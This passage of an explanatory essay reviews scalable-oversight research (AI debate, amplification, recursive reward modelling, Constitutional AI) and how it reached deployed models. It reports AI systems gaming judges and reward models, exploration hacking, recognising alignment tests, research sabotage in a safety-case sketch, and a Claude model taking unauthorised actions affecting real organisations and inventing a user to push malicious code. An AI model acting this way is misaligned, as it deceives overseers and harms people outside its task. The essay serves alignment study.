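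Judge hacking may also generalize to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. The gap between Alice's rewards on training problems and on new ones was smaller when a judge supplied the rewards than when the answer key did. This contrast was larger when the researchers trained on a fifth of the data. They suggest that a trick that fools the judge works on many problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, rewarding cheating on a few problems could teach a model to cheat on many others.

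### The hopes of 2018

Irving and colleagues had hoped for honest play at equilibrium, stable training and little loss of capability.

The 2026 experiments do not directly test the hope about honesty, because they changed the rules of the game. In the original version, Bob can agree with Alice and still win. In the Google DeepMind version, he earns more only when the judge is less willing to accept her answer. If she is right, honesty gains him nothing, so the rules reward his constant attacks. The researchers accept this, comparing Bob to a defence attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt. After training, they keep only Alice's opening solution. The goal has changed from two honest players to one player who gives correct answers.

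The researchers also told Alice to give wrong answers, to see whether training would overcome the instruction. Alice complied at first, and sometimes revealed the instruction by writing that it was supposed to be wrong. By the end of training, Alice was ignoring the instruction, and its peak accuracy was similar to that of a normal run. The researchers call this a relatively mild test. A model that had learned to mislead during earlier training might be harder to correct.

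Irving and colleagues had worried about a cycle in which honest players forget how to catch lies and lying returns. The Google DeepMind team looked for cycles by matching each player against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. Alice kept improving for about the first 40% of training and Bob for about the first 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and there was no clear cycling. This is encouraging for stability but only weak evidence about the cycle Irving and colleagues described, because Bob never became honest and so never had a chance to forget how to attack.

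In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou report a less encouraging result for prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to handle obfuscated arguments. They used reinforcement learning on questions about long texts and found misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

With debate, Alice's accuracy levelled off 2.6 points below the ceiling, for reasons the researchers do not understand, and training took longer. Irving and colleagues had argued that some loss of capability might be acceptable, because answers that a system cannot explain may be too dangerous to use. Reaching the ceiling also requires training on correct answers, which nobody has for the tasks debate is meant for. The relevant alternative for those tasks is training with a judge but no critic, and accuracy under that method peaked lower than with debate and then fell.

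None of these debate experiments used rewards supplied by people. The Google DeepMind team expects current models to judge the training of their successors, while people write the rules and audit the results. Carro and colleagues see a risk in such automation because debate helped their human judges but not most of their weaker model judges.

Mathematics is also easier for a judge to check than most of the work that people will want to supervise, because the judge can often redo a calculation but can't check a research plan or an answer to a question of values that way. Although Bob kept the judge accurate for much longer, further training might still produce arguments that get past both Bob and the judge.

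The gap in ability was small too. At her peak, Alice solved about 75% of the new problems, and the judge could solve 67% of them without help.

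## What reached deployed AI systems

No major AI company appears to have reported training a product by debate, by amplification as Christiano and colleagues described it, or by a full series of recursive reward models. Companies have instead described training methods in which one model judges or improves another's answers. The best documented of these is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed in 2022 for its chat assistants.

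### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests without anyone having to label harmful answers. They wrote 16 short principles about harm, which they called a constitution. They started from an assistant that human feedback had trained only to be helpful, so it readily answered harmful requests. Training then had three steps:

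1. The assistant answers a harmful request and then criticises its own answer according to one of the principles, picked at random. In one example, it recommends an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, then writes that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
2. The assistant rewrites its answer in light of the critique. It repeats the first two steps until it has four revisions for each request. The researchers then train a fresh model to give the revised answers directly.
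3. The new model writes two answers to each request, and a separate feedback model picks the one that better fits a principle. Training then proceeds as with human feedback, using these choices for harm and human choices for helpfulness.

The feedback model made 182,831 comparisons about harm, while people made 135,296 about helpfulness. People therefore still supplied about 43% of the comparisons.

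The first two steps resemble amplification. A model produces better answers when it gets extra time and instructions, and another model learns to give those answers without the extra steps. The human role is very different, though.

| Task | In amplification | In Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to examine | The human expert, and later a model that imitates the expert | A random draw from principles that people wrote |
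| Producing the improved answer | The expert, by combining replies from copies of the system | The assistant, by revising its own answer |
| Comparing answers during training | Nobody, because the system copies the team's answers | A model for harm, and people for helpfulness |

The models that judged harm had only the principles and a few worked examples to learn from, with no recordings of an expert doing the task.

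Bai and colleagues cited the 2018 papers on amplification and debate as proposals for scaling supervision and thanked Christiano for discussions, so the influence is documented. But they described their method as an extension of reinforcement learning from human feedback. It doesn't split questions into parts or use the improved model to supervise a more capable one. The experiment tested whether a model could take over work that people were able to do, such as recognizing that an answer explains how to rob a shop. This is easier than supervising work that people cannot judge.

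Hired workers rated the final assistant as less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new method, because the researchers told these workers to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones, whereas the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion.

The model's critiques of its own answers were often inaccurate or overstated, but its revisions were usually less harmful than the original answers. Large models did about as well when they revised without writing a critique first. Bai and colleagues kept the critique step partly because it might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

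The assistant could also learn to exploit the reward model. After too much training, it sometimes responded to harmful requests too harshly, or told the user "you are valid, valued, and cared for" whether or not that was relevant. When the feedback model reasoned before choosing, it became almost certain of every choice, and the assistant's answers became more extreme. The researchers got better results by limiting the feedback model's stated confidence to between 40% and 60%.

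### Critics and graders in products

Constitutional AI went from a 2022 experiment into products at two companies. Anthropic lists it among the training methods for Claude Opus 4 in the model's system card, a May 2025 report on how the model was built and tested. The Chinese company DeepSeek said it also used the approach for its V3 model, with V3's own votes as feedback.

OpenAI described a related method for its o-series reasoning models in December 2024. A model reads safety rules and reasons about how they apply to a request, and a second model filters out poor answers. The first model is then trained to respond the same way without seeing the rules. Like amplification, this method gives a model help and then distills the results, but OpenAI compared it with Constitutional AI and human feedback, so it may not have come from amplification.

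Recursive reward modelling has a more direct link to deployed systems. The OpenAI researchers who built CriticGPT saw critique as the first step of recursive reward modelling, and the company said in June 2024 that it had begun to integrate similar critics into its human raters' work. It did not say how many ratings the critics would influence, or whether models trained on those ratings were better.

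In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that researchers at AI companies read their competitors' system cards to learn about alignment training, but seldom find enough detail. Outsiders can often learn that a company uses model graders, but find it much harder to learn how often people check the grades or what share of the training depends on them.

OpenAI hid the model's private reasoning from the grader during reinforcement learning, so that the model would not learn to write reasoning that merely looked good. Anthropic was apparently less strict. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says the company exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". Rewarding reasoning for how it looks may make it less useful to people who later read it to find out what a model is planning.

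### Rewards for single steps

Ought had asked people to judge arguments one step at a time. In 2023, OpenAI did something similar for mathematics by collecting about 800,000 human labels on individual steps of model-written solutions. A reward model trained on these labels picked out correct solutions better than one trained only on final answers. The project shared a concern with the 2018 proposals, and Leike, who had led the paper on recursive reward modelling, worked on it. But its raters could see the problem and the preceding steps, so it did not test whether people can judge a small piece without seeing the whole.

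DeepSeek tried rewarding individual reasoning steps when training its reasoning model R1, and reported in January 2025 that this had not worked well. It was hard to define a step and to tell whether one was correct. The model could also learn to exploit a learned reward model. DeepSeek instead used a program to check final answers in subjects such as mathematics. This made the reward more reliable, but the program did not check the reasoning that led to the answers.

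### Agents that delegate

Anthropic's 2025 research assistant looks much more like the team in amplification. A lead agent splits a question into parts, gives them to other agents that search at the same time, and combines what they find. On Anthropic's internal test, this team scored 90.2% higher than a single agent. But it used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and Anthropic found on another test that token use explained most of the variation in performance. Some of the gain may therefore come from using more tokens rather than from dividing the question well.

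The result supports a version of assumption 1, that several copies of a system can do better than one, but a model coordinated them instead of a person. Moonshot, another Chinese company, went further with Kimi K2.5 in 2026 by using reinforcement learning to train a coordinator that delegates to fixed copies of the model. The rewards depended largely on the task's result, whereas amplification's coordinator would learn from a person. Both systems structurally resemble amplification, but neither company presented its system as an application of it.

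### Are reasoning models iterated amplification?

A reasoning model writes out long reasoning before it answers. Some people regard its training as iterated amplification, because thinking longer makes the model more capable and training then builds on the results. DeepSeek's R1 is a well-documented example. After a first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek collected about 600,000 samples of the model's reasoning that led to acceptable answers and used them to train the original base model again.

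R1's training cycle is similar to amplification's, but R1 learned to write out the long reasoning, whereas amplification trains X to answer without it. AlphaZero had also improved by learning from the results of its own search, so game-playing programs may have influenced both methods more than either method influenced the other.

The first of Christiano's three conditions for amplification to stay safe is that a team of well-behaved copies also behaves well. For a reasoning model, this would mean that a well-behaved model stays that way when it thinks for longer. An expert guides the process in amplification, but no person guides a reasoning model's thinking. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named motivated reasoning as one of two alignment problems involved. More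 reasoning may sometimes help a model rationalise taking a harmful action.

The second condition is that distillation preserves good behaviour as long as the overseer is smart enough. A program that checks only final answers is a poor overseer. Suppose a model solves a programming task honestly in 20% of its attempts and tricks the tests in another 5%. The program accepts both, so one in five accepted solutions is a cheat. A model that learns to imitate the accepted solutions could then cheat about 20% of the time, up from 5%.

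The third condition is that amplification makes the overseer smart enough to supervise the next system. This matters little in mathematics with known answers, because the developer can already check the result reliably. It would matter for open-ended work, where a grader that reasons for longer might catch more mistakes. That would be a use of amplification for oversight, but companies have published little evidence on whether their graders can still catch mistakes as the models they grade improve.

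Reasoning models therefore gain ability in much the way amplification was supposed to, but their training alone meets none of the three conditions. Developers have to get safe behaviour from other methods, such as Constitutional AI or monitoring.

### What keeps deployed models safe

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives several reasons for thinking that misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, including that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report calls it only "somewhat unlikely" that Anthropic's training processes produced hidden misalignment of this kind.

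METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July. They credited the models' limited capabilities more than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

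The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already reached a similar verdict, also relying on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4. If limited capability is the main protection, the absence of a catastrophe caused by these models is little evidence that their training would work for stronger ones.

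Hubinger took a more favourable view of the training in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff. He judged most current models to be "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. Both judgements could be right, because a model can behave well in ordinary use even if nobody has strong evidence about how it would behave with more power.

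Tests could provide that evidence, but models increasingly recognise them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in one set of tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If the model would behave worse when it thought it was unobserved, these tests might not reveal it, though considering the possibility of a test does not mean that it behaved differently as a result. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

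In an earlier test, the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. When the institute later replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The improvement could therefore come from better training or from better recognition of tests. Cotra similarly argues that good scores on alignment benchmarks may only show that training taught a model to game them.

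Christiano used the incident as an example in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the model had invented a user to help persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code. Christiano was concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. He had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, and warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

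The incident does not show that rewarding high scores caused the behaviour, and the forecast depends heavily on how fast AI improves. But the concern also applies to the methods that reached products, because a model grader produces a score too. In an interview the same month, summarised in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, Christiano said he expected better graders to help for the next few generations of models. He thought no single current approach had a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control, and he hoped AI systems would find a solution themselves. People, or graders they trust, would then have to judge whether that solution was right.

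## How researchers judged whether an experiment tested the idea

Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about which experiments count as evidence for or against these proposals. Much of the argument took place on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites, where people made objections and concessions that rarely appear in papers. But the participants were a narrow group. Christiano, Irving, Leike and Barnes were often discussing their own proposals or experiments, and few posts came from the people paid to judge debates or from safety engineers in industries such as aviation. Conference decisions reflect the views of a wider group of machine learning researchers, but an acceptance or a prize does not show which part of a paper persuaded them.

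### One proposal or two

In November 2018 the computer scientist Wei Dai asked, in the discussion of Vika's post, whether recursive reward modelling was just part of Christiano's plan. Christiano had already written about applying reward modelling recursively. Wei Dai was glad that the plan might get more resources, but disappointed that DeepMind might not be working on an independent alternative. The answer also affects how to read experiments, because if the two proposals are the same idea, a failure of one counts against both.

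Leike was "not entirely sure" of the answer. The DeepMind team had understood amplification quite differently, as training a system to imitate an expert's reasoning. In its broader sense, amplification seemed to Leike to include debate, recursive reward modelling and even AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, and he wrote that it was not obvious to him what it excluded.

Christiano replied that iterated amplification covers any procedure that alternates between two steps. The first step makes a system more capable, usually by splitting a task among copies of it, and the second trains an efficient system on the results. Recursive reward modelling fits this description, although Christiano understood that the DeepMind team had reached it mostly independently. Debate does not obviously fit. The process does not need a human, because it could start from a simple program that reasons in a suitably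 cooperative way.

A definition this broad makes it hard to say what would count against amplification. Ought's trees of questions grew too large to finish, but a supporter could respond by choosing another way to make the system more capable. AlphaGo's success is not much evidence for amplification either, because the rules of Go guaranteed correct feedback.

Christiano called the framework mainly "an analysis tool", and it did help separate the problem into parts. But an experiment can refute only a version that specifies how the copies help and how the system learns from them. The puzzle experiments tested one such version, so their success didn't settle much about the others, and a failure wouldn't have either.

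### Yudkowsky's challenge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a long criticism of amplification in March 2018. He mainly questioned the assumption that a team of well-behaved copies of an AI also behaves well. He imagined a huge bureaucracy of decent people who each work for one day and pass messages to one another. Together they might carry out a calculation that none of them understands. Their decency would then not affect the outcome, because nobody could tell whether the calculation served a good or bad purpose.

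Yudkowsky also pointed out that it is easier to check that a system does a task than to check that it does nothing else. For example, anyone can test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but that test would not show whether the program also manipulates the computer's memory to send out phone signals.

Both objections apply to the puzzle experiments that Christiano and colleagues published later that year. The researchers measured only X's accuracy, so they could have found that training was unstable, but not that the team had become capable of something its members would have opposed.

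Christiano agreed that well-behaved parts are not enough. In Christiano's view, a system becomes misaligned because some process inside it is optimising for the wrong thing. The plan was to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them without creating one, and repeat. Christiano thought the dispute with Yudkowsky was about how far people can divide up difficult thinking, and hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which they would predict different results. Yudkowsky would first have to say more precisely what he expected to fail.

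That is a reasonable way to test whether a divided team can come up with difficult ideas. It would address Yudkowsky's other concern only if the researchers also checked for harmful side effects, which an answer key for the task would not reveal.

A defender of amplification later argued that the gap between overseer and system should always be small, because each aligned system only has to help train a slightly stronger one. Another participant guessed Yudkowsky would respond that any learning process powerful enough to produce the first aligned system might already be powerful enough to develop dangerous aims. If so, the chain of systems would have no safe starting point, and experiments on later systems would not reveal the problem.

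Wei Dai raised a different omission in the 2018 discussion of recursive reward modelling. People's judgement may be reliable only in familiar situations, and a very capable system could change a user's surroundings until that judgement fails. Leike agreed that this was important but considered it outside the paper's scope, since aligning one agent with one user seemed the hardest technical part. Wei Dai doubted that anyone could define that smaller problem without understanding how people's judgement goes wrong, but added that working on an easier version might still be good practice if researchers said clearly what it left out.

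### The case for present models

When Burns and colleagues introduced weak-to-strong training, they similarly complained that earlier studies, including those on book summaries, critiques and sandwiching, had people supervise existing models without addressing the core challenges of supervising superhuman ones. They still wanted to experiment on present models so that researchers could try a method, see how it fails and improve it.

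Julian Michael, who led the 2023 debate study at New York University, explained the reasoning behind sandwiching in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. If a method lets non-experts supervise an AI system well enough to reach expert performance, that is evidence that experts could use the same method to get reliable work beyond their own level.

This argument assumes that both steps are difficult for similar reasons. A non-expert may only lack facts or training that experts already know how to explain, whereas an expert supervising a superhuman system may face reasoning that nobody has explained. Sandwiching can therefore rule out a method that fails even at the easier step, but success there is weaker evidence that the method would work at the harder one.

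### How reliable is reliable enough?

Judges at New York University gained nothing from reading one argument for each answer. They had little time, and neither side could reply to the other. In *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, Bowman (2022) called the result "a very slight update" towards thinking that debate is difficult to use. Christiano was more willing to say what would count as a serious failure, writing that debates with many turns could probably handle such questions, and that if they could not, that would be a significant update about debate or about human reasoning.

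Barnes had tried debates about long texts and did not expect them to work robustly. People often sense that a passage implies something without knowing which words gave them that impression, so they cannot defend it in a debate. Bowman accepted that debate would fail on some questions, but cared whether it worked on a large class of questions and whether, when it failed, it produced a draw instead of a wrong verdict.

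In the 2023 experiment, judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, which partly supported Christiano's prediction. After habryka (2023), in *Debate helps supervise human experts [Paper]*, shared the study, one critic called it effectively a negative result. The gain was small, its p-value was 0.04, and the other comparisons between debate and consultancy were not significant. The critic also suspected that academic incentives would have led the researchers to present almost any result as promising.

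One of the researchers replied that the group had already published two negative results on debate. The group had also chosen the comparison between human debaters and human consultants in advance as its main test, which largely answers the complaint about multiple comparisons. The researcher added that each debate took about two hours of people's time, and that the only information the judge lacked was the contents of a story that takes about half an hour to read.

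The two most accurate judges, both of whom had worked on the study, made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged. Judges with an 84% success rate would have about a 0.2% chance of getting all 36 right. Singling out the best judges afterwards exaggerates the result, but their record suggests that skill and care could raise accuracy well above the average.

In a 2025 discussion of prover-estimator debate, Barnes argued for a different kind of experiment, with well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question. Success would mean that the judges get the correct answer "with very high reliability". An experiment that aims only for a statistically significant gain over a baseline needs many examples, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Irving agreed, and said that this high standard had distinguished Barnes's earlier experiments from some later ones.

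Disproving a strong claim can take far fewer debates than measuring a modest improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 74% to 84%, an experimenter needs roughly 250 debates and 250 consultancies, or about 1,000 hours of work at two hours each. But if a method is claimed to be right 99% of the time and fails twice in the first ten debates, the claim is almost certainly false, because a method that accurate would fail that often only about 0.4% of the time. The researchers can spend the remaining hours studying the two failures, much as the OpenAI team did with its physics puzzles.

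Barnes's standard suits the search for a method that can withstand a determined liar, but it is less useful for choosing between two imperfect methods, because both would fail it. A training signal that is right 84% of the time may be considerably better than one that is right 74% of the time, even if neither is safe to rely on.

Another participant in the 2025 discussion proposed a test of whether honest debaters can find stable arguments. The debaters argue over whether a textbook proof that the judge cannot see uses a particular theorem. Since there may be other correct proofs, the debaters have to discuss which one a textbook would naturally choose. This requires judgement similar to that used in planning research, though the test again relies on hiding a text from the judge.

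### What a safety case would need

In a safety case, a developer uses evidence to argue that a system will be safe in the setting where people will use it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate, and concluded that the argument was "not strong with current techniques". All four researchers were affiliated with the UK AI Security Institute, including Irving, who had proposed debate in 2018 with Christiano and Amodei.

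Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, where it might sabotage the work by producing false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. Debate continues to supply training feedback while the agent is in use. The case depends on four claims:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Main gap in 2025 |
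|---|---|---|
| Training has taught both debaters to play close to their best | Proof that efficient players exist, signs that further training would gain little, and evidence that the model is not avoiding better strategies | Nobody knew how to obtain the last kind of evidence |
| When both play this well, the system is rarely wrong | Proof that a short debate matches a full one, trial debates to measure human error, and evidence that small errors do not change the answer | Buhl and colleagues left the evidence on small errors blank |
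| The error rate stays low during use | Evidence that continued training is frequent enough and correctly set up | This approach fails where a few errors could be disastrous |
| The remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm | An estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take, and a calculation of how many the agent could get away with | Subtle sabotage might build up over several research papers |

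To support the first claim, researchers have to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a high-reward strategy so that training never reinforces it. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. One partial check is to keep training one debater, Bob, while leaving the other, Alice, unchanged. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she was not exploration hacking.

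For the last claim, suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions in one session and 0.5% of them are bad, which is ten on average. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about each one, since the errors that debate misses may be exactly those a scheming system would choose. The setting may still be safe if sabotage requires 100 bad actions, but not if one false number in a table is enough.

The published experiments test very little of these claims. The hidden-story debates measure how well judges decide, which is one part of the second claim. In Google DeepMind's 2026 training experiment, both players eventually stopped improving, as the first claim requires, but a model that was holding back would also appear to stop improving. Debate's 2018 assumptions included nothing like the fourth claim, because it concerns where developers use the system rather than how they train it.

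The sketch also redefines honesty as giving correct answers. This makes honesty easier to measure, but a system could give correct answers for reasons unrelated to wanting to be truthful.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a 2026 critique, presents the views of safety engineers, whom the forum discussions mostly leave out. Safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to identify and reduce hazards. The critique argues that AI researchers have borrowed the term but tend to write their justifications after development, to explain why a finished system is acceptable to deploy. This criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, which is meant to guide research and includes measures during training and use. But the sketch examines only one threat, research sabotage, and leaves malicious code and the agent's escape for separate arguments.

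### A prize-winning experiment

Leading conferences have accepted debate experiments with positive, mixed and negative results. In 2022, New York University's negative result on two-turn debate appeared at a workshop at NeurIPS. In 2024, NeurIPS accepted the mixed results of Kenton and colleagues for its main programme. That year, the International Conference on Machine Learning gave a Best Paper award to *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, in which models argued about stories hidden from the judge.

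Three decisions are too few to show that reviewers prefer positive results, and the papers also differed in scale. But a prize for a contribution to research does not show that a method is safe to use. The prize-winning experiment could not have established any of the safety case's four claims, and Buhl and colleagues cited it among the limited data on how well debate works in practice.

One reader had already criticized the winning paper online, saying that its summary overstated the result. The reader thought that hidden stories were a narrow subject, and that using them seemed to assume a judge as intelligent as the debaters but less informed. Dan Valentine, one of the researchers, agreed that debate needed tests in other areas and promised to add caveats to the summary. The published version still says that debate "consistently helps" models and people answer questions.

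Another reader objected to the title and suggested changing "Leads" to "Led" so that policymakers would not mistake an experimental result for a general law. The first critic defended the title as a reasonable way to make a point briefly. In a separate discussion, somebody warned that partial successes in debate research could do harm by making developers overconfident. A researcher replied that this argument would also count against most safety work in other fields, where new precautions have generally reduced risk. The person who gave the warning answered that engineers in those fields usually understand what they build and can recover from a failure.

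These disputes are often about whether a result could have counted against the idea, whether the experiment left out the hardest part, and whether success would carry over to stronger systems. The prize-winning experiment meets the first test fairly well, because it could have found that judges gained nothing from the debates or that more persuasive debaters made them less accurate.

However, the researchers had first spent a few weeks on tasks where nothing was hidden, without success. Valentine did not consider those failures strong evidence against debate, because the models were untrained and only the most capable ones could judge at all. That is plausible, but the researchers still chose hidden stories partly because debate worked there, so the result shows only that debate can work under favourable conditions.

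Valentine also said it would be "an update against debate for me" if a future model debated with GPT-4 as the judge and nothing hidden, on tasks where the newer model was much better, and GPT-4 still did no better than when answering alone. The experiment by Kenton and colleagues came close to this test, and judges weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing. The 2026 results on code and logic were more favourable for the most capable pairs of models, which supports Valentine's explanation that earlier judges were too weak.

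Hiding the story from the judge imitates a lack of information but not an inability to follow the reasoning, so whether the experiment left out the hardest part depends on which problem future judges will mainly have. Elasky and Nakasako considered it more relevant to AI systems overseeing one another to give the judge full access to the material, but suitable tasks with full access are scarce. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, they report discarding some datasets because the answer keys were unreliable and others because the models already got nearly everything right.

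The best reason to expect the result to carry over was that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. One participant in the online discussion argued that choosing the best of several arguments closely imitates reinforcement learning. Valentine was more cautious about using language models as judges, and would not have been surprised if human debaters who knew the judge was a model found odd tactics that broke the pattern. In 2026, trained critics found such tactics, including emotive language and invented quotations.
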